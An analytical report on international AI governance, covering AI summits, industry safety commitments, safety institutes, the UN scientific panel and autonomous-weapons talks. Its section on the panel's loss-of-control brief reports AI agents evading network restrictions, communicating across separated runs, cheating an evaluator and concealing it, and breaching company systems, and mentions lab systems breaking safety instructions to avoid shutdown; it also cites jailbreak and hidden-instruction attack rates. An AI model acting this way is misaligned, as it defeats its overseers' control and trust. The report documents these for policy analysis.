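The final texts show how much the summits' focus changed. The shares below are the percentage of each text's words that appear in paragraphs mainly about risk, safety or security.

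| Summit | Countries on the text | US | China | Approximate length | Share on risk, safety or security | Months since last summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | 1,100 words | Two-thirds | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 | Yes | No | 1,700 words | Half | 6½ |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | 800 words | 9% | 9 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | 900 words | 11% | 12 |
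| Geneva, June 2027 | – | – | – | – | – | 16 |

Someone else might classify a few paragraphs differently, especially at Bletchley, where one paragraph mixes safety with privacy and bias. Bletchley would still be above half without that paragraph. New Delhi's 11% slightly overstates its attention to safety, because its security paragraphs do not describe anything that could go wrong.

The gaps between summits have also grown, from six and a half months between Bletchley and Seoul to sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. At the rate of progress described earlier, about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best models would gain about 8 points in the first gap and about 19 in the second. Progress was slower in 2023 and 2024, so the estimate for the first gap is too high and the actual difference is larger.

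Co-chairs provide some continuity between summits, though they seem to carry forward their own interests. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, where half of the ministers' statement was about risk. India co-chaired the Paris summit, whose themes of access and development became the core of the New Delhi summit a year later. With so few summits, this evidence is only suggestive.

The Swiss government seems to have noticed the problem. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Albert Rosti, a member of the government, wants to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue. But the plans so far are for an event. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council appoints Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations,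 and estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The Council hopes for partnerships that will last beyond the summit, but does not mention a permanent staff.

### The case for a wider agenda

The hosts can reply that a wider agenda kept more countries involved. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian public broadcaster's News On AIR, makes a version of this argument by presenting the long list of endorsers as a broad global consensus on using AI for growth and social good. Most countries do not build frontier models and cannot restrain those who do. A summit about the risks of those models offers them little, whereas one about access, skills and energy gives their ministers a reason to come.

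The numbers partly support this. Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley text, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list. The New Delhi text was also the first final text since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed.

But Bletchley got both of them to agree to a text that was mostly about danger, so a wide agenda wasn't necessary in 2023. Paris had a wide agenda, and the United States still didn't sign. The American government had changed between those two meetings, which probably explains more than the breadth of the agenda does. In New Delhi, the United States endorsed a text that placed no demands on its companies. On the participation test, the summits regained the one government that can regulate most frontier developers, but only by giving up the part of the text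 that would have made its signature valuable.

Yoshua Bengio has defended the summits on other grounds. Shortly before the New Delhi meeting, he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that he did not expect treaties from it, but that countries can coordinate informally and such events help them do so. This may well be true, since officials who have met can call each other more easily. But it is very hard to check from outside, and nothing in the public record of the 2026 incidents shows governments using contacts they had made at a summit.

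### What became of the Seoul commitments

The companies at Seoul promised more than the governments did. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the French summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. A company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate".

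Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Publishing a framework was the simplest part of the promise, but by November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty had still not done it, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI).

The deadline seems to have helped. In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks, more than double the number at the start of 2025. That implies about five companies had one six weeks before the Paris summit. Legislation may explain some of the later frameworks as much as the deadline does, since lawmakers had begun to include such frameworks in reporting rules.

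Twelve of the safety frameworks that AI companies have published scored low in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment for SaferAI, a group that studies how AI companies manage risk. The assessment used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it organizes itself to do so. The paper accepts that low scores may be natural in a young field, and aviation is a hard standard for an industry that has managed these risks for only a few years. The more damaging finding is that many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

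It is harder still to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that compliance was often unclear and proposed that outside reviewers check it. By May 2025, two companies, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, had promised to commission such reviews.

Some evidence suggests that the frameworks matter when a company takes them seriously. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. This is what the commitments describe. However, *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that these three developers already had frameworks before Seoul, and that the commitments drew on them. The summit did more to spread the practice to other companies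 than to change what these three did.

The 2026 incidents exposed a gap in the Seoul commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the companies that Reuters connected with the incidents, had all signed the commitments. Signatories agreed to share sensitive information with "trusted actors", including their home governments. OpenAI is headquartered in the United States, so the commitments gave it no specific duty to tell Australia.

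In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argued in an open letter that voluntary industry commitments are not enough. They want an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

### The International AI Safety Report

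The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, chaired by Bengio, on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The report has outlasted the agenda that led to it. An interim version appeared around the Seoul summit. The first full edition, nearly 300 pages long with contributions from 96 experts, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report works differently from a summit text. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content (Bengio, 2026). A government can therefore comment on a finding it dislikes but can't remove it. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, also provide the report with a permanent staff, which the summits lack. Its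 contributors include Chinese researchers, such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who were senior advisers to the 2025 updates.

In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues published the first of two shorter "Key Updates" to their report, explaining in the foreword that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. In about a year, the time horizon of leading models (the length of the tasks they could complete) had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, models released in early 2024 had answered fewer than 5% correctly, while the best models answered about 26% by August 2025.

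The second update, on safeguards, followed in November. It found that attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's defenses about half the time by hiding instructions in the material the model reads.

The updates are a sensible but partial answer to the timing problem. They were easy to introduce because the chair could decide to publish them without a new mandate or negotiation. But the first came nine months after the full report, so a government that wanted to know in July 2025 whether models had become better at helping hackers would have needed another source.

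Critics have also questioned the report's scope. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the first edition focused mainly on technical ways to reduce risk. The paper argues that a reliable system can still be unsafe, because safety also depends on the people and organizations around it. The Australian breach supports this argument, since better training might have stopped the agent but would not have made OpenAI write to the right office sooner.

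A more serious doubt is whether governments use the report. It makes no policy recommendations, so it depends on them to act on its findings. The ministers at Seoul welcomed the interim version and looked forward to the final one. The Paris statement does not mention the report, although the first full edition had come out less than two weeks earlier. The New Delhi declaration does not mention it either, even though the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report had said in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that the findings would inform discussions there. The findings may still have informed those discussions. Governments now have a second such document to use or disregard, the UN panel's yearly report.

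### The network of institutes

Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link them. It suggested that the institutes might share information about models, create tests together, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". If they had set up that monitoring, someone would have been responsible for receiving OpenAI's message in 2026.

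The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them, and in early 2025 it presented its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The network therefore includes the country where most frontier developers are based, but not China, where nearly all the others are.

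The members' funding is very unequal: £100 million over two years for Britain's institute, up to $10 million set aside by the US Congress for the American one in 2024, and 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for Canada's.

Access to models is just as uneven. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release, and the British institute tested some of the same models alongside it. The other members have had to rely mostly on models that anyone can download. By 2026 the US government was also influencing when models were released. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July. An institute in Kenya or Australia could not have obtained such a delay.

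### Testing the same model in ten languages

The network's joint tests best show what international technical work involves. The first was a 2024 pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. American, British and Singaporean testers examined its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts not found in a text it was given, and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in method, even in how each team hosted the model, could change the results.

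Singapore then led a larger exercise on safeguards, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Developers test their models mostly in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in Swahili. The institutes tested two downloadable models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (prompts worded to trick a model out of its safeguards).

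After each model answered the prompts, the institutes had to decide whether its answers were acceptable, which was the harder part. They had another AI model grade the answers, which is fast and cheap, and people also reviewed them.

The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, so a Kenyan or Malaysian regulator cannot tell from an English test how a model will behave at home. The AI grader's reliability also varied by language. The participants concluded that future tests need translations that fit the local culture, grading instructions that someone has already tried to break, and clearer guidance for human reviewers.

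This matters for any plan to compare tests across countries. If the Korean institute finds that a model refuses 85% of harmful requests and the Kenyan institute finds 75%, the model may be less safe in Swahili. But the translator may also have softened a prompt, the AI grader may have misread an evasive answer as a helpful one, or the reviewers in the two countries may have applied different standards. The limited number of prompts adds some noise. If the institutes spread 6,000 prompts evenly over ten languages and five types of harm, each combination had about 120, which gives a refusal rate of 80% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

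A treaty or law that imposes a duty when a model crosses a capability threshold would face the same difficulty. Two governments could agree on the threshold and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it. Joint exercises would let them discover such disagreements before they mattered, which is a good reason to hold the exercises even when the results look dull.

The exercises also show the network's limits. Testing downloadable models required no company's permission, but the most capable models are usually not available to download. Testing refusals also reveals little about whether an agent might break into a website while doing an innocent task. The network's later work on agents comes closer to addressing that problem.

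### Does technical work survive politics better?

The institutes went through the same political change as the summits, and most of them kept working. In February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By the end of the year the network of institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All three had dropped "safety" from their names, much as the summit declarations had dropped the word, but model testing continued.

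One explanation is that technical work requires less political agreement. Testers in Singapore and Britain can compare results without their ministers agreeing on wording about regulation, whereas a declaration needs the support of every signatory again at each summit. Governments also want the testing skills for national security, if not for safety.

Changes in national policy can still disrupt technical work. The ten-language report lists the network's other nine founding members as participants but not the United States, so the exercise went ahead without the institute that has the strongest claim on American developers' cooperation. Both the network and the safety report also depend heavily on Britain for money and staff, so a change of policy in London would be much harder for them to survive than the one in Washington has been so far.

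## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Dialogue each year. Neither depends on one government's money or starts over with each new host.

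### What the Assembly set up

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Experts apply through an open call, the UN Secretary-General recommends a list of 40, and the Assembly appoints them. At most two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

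The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can report, for instance, that current tests miss a dangerous behaviour, but it can't tell governments to require better tests. Its job is to analyse existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to demand data from companies or governments.

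Neither body may deal with military AI, and negotiators tightened this limit during the summer of 2025. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a June draft, applied the limit only to the resolution itself. By 17 July, the United Nations draft applied it to everything the panel and the Dialogue would do. The boundary is awkward because the panel can study an agent that breaks into servers for a company's test team, but not the same agent when an army uses it. The exclusion may have been necessary for agreement, since the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

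The agreement broke down in February 2026, when Secretary-General António Guterres nominated the panel's 40 members and the United States objected that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed all 40 anyway, by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Under a consensus rule, the American objection could have stopped the panel. But the vote gave the panel no power over American companies, and Kratsios made much the same objection at the Security Council seven months later.

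The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society groups attend alongside governments. Each year two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, which delegations do not have to approve. This avoids weeks of bargaining over wording and prevents any delegation from blocking the summary, but it also means that no government has agreed to its contents.

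The Assembly gave the two bodies no budget of their own. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited public donations from governments, companies and foundations.

### The first session

Consultations began in January 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means help with the computing power, skills and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. The submissions were voluntary, so they may not represent governments as a whole, but the governments' ranking is consistent with what happened to the AI summits as more countries joined them.

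According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE puts total attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers, while the Global Network Initiative puts it at 2,200. A meeting of 163 delegations can't negotiate much under any rules, because giving each one five minutes to speak would take more than 13 hours, or most of two working days.

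Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This figure is hard to take literally, because 87 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, leaving only about 106 UN members that had not. Still, the Dialogue reached many governments that do not belong to the G7 or the OECD and did not attend the early summits.

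The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September, nine weeks after the session. According to the UN Innovation Network, they made general points about AI's promise and unequal access, observed that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and recommended the UN as a place to govern it together.

The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Under the resolution, its co-chairs must consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both bodies. The President of the General Assembly appointed the new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October,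 six and a half months before the session.

### The panel's first report

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members and five days before the Geneva session. Ressa told reporters that the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

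Even with that filter, the panel reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. At that rate, it would grow roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the Geneva and New York sessions. The panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

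Most governments are badly placed to judge such findings themselves. They lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and the safety tools they might use often rely on the limited test data that companies choose to disclose. Computing power is also concentrated, with the United States holding 75% of the capacity of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%.

The panel described an "evidence dilemma", which The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes. Governments want good evidence before they regulate, but by the time it exists it may be too late to act. The panel's insistence on consensus adds to the delay, because findings that rest on one or two recent experiments have to wait. The delay may be worth accepting for credibility with 193 governments, but it leaves the annual report poorly suited to covering recent events. The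 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) promised shorter thematic briefs during the year to cover them.

### The brief on loss of control

The first brief came out on 21 September and dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel summarizes the events in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

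Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal that conflicted with what people want, was able to pursue that goal, and operated in an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions were present in this case, in a real system rather than a laboratory.

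The panel offered two compatible explanations. The default is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. What a government asks for should depend on how much weight it gives each explanation. Better network security would deal with careless containment, but if the training is at fault, better containment may work only until agents understand it well enough to plan around it.

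The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks, but made no recommendations. In practice, informing is hard to separate from prescribing, because a finding that safeguards are falling behind suggests that they should be improved. The UN's own news service covered the brief under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026), and one panel member, Qinghua Lu, said that existing safeguards needed adapting and new ones needed developing.

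The brief's most useful finding for the design of forums is that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. The brief itself is an example, because the Medicare breach, a case from the same summer involving the same company, was not yet public when the panel was writing. Australia's prime minister disclosed it two days after the brief came out.

### Is ten weeks fast?

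Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The brief appeared 67 days after Hugging Face's report. On the recent trend, the top score on Epoch AI's index rises by two or three points in that time, so the systems the brief covered were still close to the frontier. Without the brief, governments would probably have waited for the panel's next annual report, which is due to inform the New York session in May.

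Several things made this speed possible. The resolution lets the panel issue briefs "as it deems necessary", so it did not need a government's request. UN officials do not review or approve its findings. The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" that it can update later. Others had already investigated, so the panel could draw on disclosures by both companies and an inquiry by the evaluator METR.

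In 2024, UN advisers proposed a group of AI experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The IPCC is much slower. It completed its last two full assessments in 2014 and 2023. Governments asked for one of its narrower special reports, on 1.5 °C of warming, in December 2015 and received it in October 2018. That took 34 months, about fifteen times as long as the AI brief.

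This comparison is too favorable to the AI panel, which was writing about one incident, while the climate scientists reviewed thousands of studies. It is fairer to compare the two panels' first reports. The AI panel's first report came ten months after its founding resolution, and the IPCC's came in 1990, a little under two years after its first meeting.

The IPCC's slow process also has an advantage. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, and a delegation that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it in later negotiations. A government that dislikes the UN panel's brief on loss of control can reply that it was never consulted, and the United States had opposed the panel from the day its members were appointed. Speed still looks like the better choice for AI, because after several years of review the agreed sentences would describe systems that companies had long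 since replaced.

Short briefs reduce only part of the delay, however. The Dialogue, which the panel exists to inform, will next meet 224 days after the brief appeared. The Security Council held its session two days after publication, but only by coincidence. The panel also can't analyse information that companies don't disclose.

### The Bridgetown summit

The UN can convene a meeting faster than the Dialogue's calendar suggests. On 23 November 2026, Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the year's incidents had prompted it. He also noted that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier.

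Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the organizers expected about 150 participants, in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The Berliner Zeitung puts the number at over 250. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state and that the scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit. Military AI was again off the agenda.

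Nobody planned to negotiate a text at the summit, but it issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said participants had also asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

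Guterres made the more ambitious request, asking governments to produce within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Gill wants governments to agree on terminology, so that an alert about a "serious incident" means the same thing in Nairobi as in Ottawa. He also wants them to make their evaluations comparable and to share lessons from serious incidents and near misses.

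"It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said before the summit. Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and could do so in different ways. This approach works well for terminology and testing methods, which governments can adopt one at a time, but less well for independent oversight, because a framework with no legal force cannot make a company open its models to an evaluator.

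The deadline is also less firm than it sounds. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* (2026) quotes Guterres, in a Romanian translation from AFP, asking governments to develop the framework in the coming year. In the UN's own report of his press conference, he asks them to "begin discussions" on it, which is far easier. He leaves office at the end of December and has promised only to recommend the subject to his successor. Gill named three occasions in 2027 to take the idea further: the Dialogue in May, the Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December, by which time the year will be over.

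The summit produced no binding commitments and no firm funding. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Berliner Zeitung found no donors named in the declaration and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The fund would address a shortage. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A UN-backed network for sharing AI skills has made more progress. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for it by July, and WAM (2026) reports that it had 27 centres in five regions by the summit.

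Mottley suggested another way for small countries to gain some control. She said her government should be able to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Macron similarly argued by video that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition for entering a market. He said that 18 heads of state and government had now signed the Paris Call, up from six governments two weeks earlier, while the Call for Control had grown from 20 countries to 32. Like the Paris Call's signatories, Barbados would need many other countries to set the same condition. Countries could use a UN framework to agree on a shared contract clause without a treaty.

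### The case for including every country

Supporters' first argument for a universal forum is legitimacy. Countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, and the countries most exposed to AI's effects have had the least say. Including those countries would be fairer, and a government is also more likely to enforce a rule it helped to write and less able to dismiss it as a rich countries' project.

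Harm also crosses borders. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by Guterres's advisory body on AI, argues that governance must be global to prevent a race to the bottom on safety and to detect incidents that involve several jurisdictions. In the Australian breach, for example, Australia waited weeks for an email even though it belonged to the network of safety institutes and had signed the Bletchley Declaration. A country outside all such arrangements could wait longer.

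The last argument concerns capacity. The panel's second brief, published the day before the Bridgetown summit, supports the case for countries testing models in their own languages, as does the safety institutes' ten-language exercise. Gill adds that risks do not come only from frontier models, since an ordinary model can do damage wherever people use it without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

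These arguments are much stronger for some tasks than for others. An incident alert system should include every country, because any of them could be affected next and adding a contact takes almost no effort. The same goes for help with testing. The arguments are weaker for rules on how companies train and release frontier models, because the United States and China have jurisdiction over nearly all of these companies. Another 190 governments could add pressure and customers, but little enforcement.

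The usual objection to a universal forum is that it can agree only on what its least ambitious members will accept. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) is sympathetic to the Dialogue but accepts that its inclusiveness, which gives it legitimacy, also makes agreement on substance harder.

Suppose each government will accept rules up to some limit of strictness. Under consensus, the lowest of these limits is the maximum strictness that can pass. A new member can lower this maximum or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Geneva's vague "areas of emerging convergence" roughly fit this prediction, although the co-chairs were describing a discussion there, not the result of a negotiation.

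One good reply is that a government's limit can shift if others offer it something in return. A country that cares little about frontier safety might accept stricter rules if they came with computing power and training, which is one reason to take the proposed fund seriously. Another is that the extra members may not be the ones setting the minimum. The governments least willing to accept rules for frontier developers have so far included the United States, and any useful small group would include it, as the G7 does. A smaller forum would help on subjects where the objections come from countries it leaves out, such as human rights, but it would do little for rules on frontier developers.

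The objection is also weaker when the forum chooses its subjects carefully. The Center on International Cooperation identifies the protection of children as a recurring theme in Geneva on which governments could move towards actual cooperation. That would be worthwhile, but protecting children is a rather different problem from dealing with agents that break into servers.

### Escaping the veto or postponing it

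So far the UN has avoided any step that a single government could block. The panel publishes without government approval, the co-chairs write their own summary, and the Bridgetown meeting had no negotiated outcome. When the United States opposed the panel's members, the General Assembly outvoted it.

The panel can do without governments' agreement, because a finding about how agents behave is no less true if a government declines to sign it. But the co-chairs' summary and the Bridgetown call are meant to get governments to act, and governments at some point have to agree to do so.

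The consultations before the New York session will be the first such point. UN negotiators usually take "agree" to mean that nobody objects, so a single delegation could weaken the common understandings to the level of the Geneva summary. In that case, leaving out negotiation in 2026 will have delayed the veto by ten months. The delay may still be useful if delegations use it to learn what the others would accept.

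The Assembly could also put a text to a vote when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, but the vote of February 2026 is a poor guide to how much that would achieve. Once the Assembly had appointed 40 scientists, it needed nothing more from the United States. A resolution on reporting AI incidents could pass over American objections, but it would need American companies to report them, and only the American government can make them do it.

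This suggests that the New York co-chairs should look for subjects on which the United States has already taken steps. Incident notification is the obvious candidate, since the United States accepted a version of it with China. The co-chairs could also record which governments support each measure, so that those governments can proceed without the rest.

The Assembly may also use the review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, at a session that opens in September 2027, well before the panel members' terms end. A government that can't veto the panel's findings could try to change the panel's mandate at that session. It would need a majority, and only one other country voted with the United States in February 2026.

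## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Governments barred the UN panel and Dialogue from covering military AI, but they have discussed one part of it, autonomous weapons, in Geneva since 2014. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks began nine years before the first AI summit and have always run under a consensus rule, so they provide a long record of how that rule affects an AI forum.

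### Twelve years without a negotiation

Autonomous weapons first came up at the UN in 2013, when the human rights investigator Christof Heyns warned that they might attack civilians unlawfully, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. In 2014 governments took up the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Each of its 128 parties decides which protocols to accept.

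Nobody votes at the CCW. A government can dislike a text and keep quiet, but a single objection can stop anything, including the agenda.

At the review conference of December 2021, most countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) says that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking those negotiations. The conference settled for ten days of talks in 2022. In 2023 the parties asked an expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which meant working out what an agreement could contain without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group finished in September 2026, at the end of its three-year term.

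By then many more governments wanted new law. Human Rights Watch had counted 40 in 2021, and in August 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put the number at 130. On 29 October, 163 states backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was one of nine that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

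The next CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). By the halfway point of the conference, campaigners had counted 98 states that had spoken in support of binding rules, which would be 77% of the CCW's parties if all 98 belonged to the convention.

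The resolution that won 163 votes in New York called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". An instrument can be voluntary, so the states that voted for it do not necessarily want a treaty. Magnus Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, quotes the wording in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). A 2024 resolution that won 161 votes urged governments to finish the experts' work and set up informal consultations for 2025, but it did not call for negotiations to start. The majority therefore grew by only two votes in two years, though it supported a stronger request.

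### How one objection changes a text

The conference started from a draft by Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer that would have had the parties negotiate a protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed finishing in 2027. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold follows the drafts through the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What the majority had given up |
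|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | – |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in square brackets, with weaker alternatives beside them | Nothing yet, but every operative part was in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mostly codifies existing law | A clear commitment to new rules |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The protocol |
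| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any decision on whether the result would be binding |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument | The word "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions |

Square brackets in a draft mark words that at least one delegation does not accept. The chair then looks for a replacement that nobody will object to. Which side gives way depends mostly on what each would lose if the meeting ended without agreement. The pro-treaty states needed a new mandate because the expert group's old one was expiring. Russia did not need one, so it could wait while the others made concessions. Its chief delegate also reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no argument made in the room could have secured Russia's agreement to negotiate.

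Løvold's employer wants a treaty, but Løvold is not the only source for the main point. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, also said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

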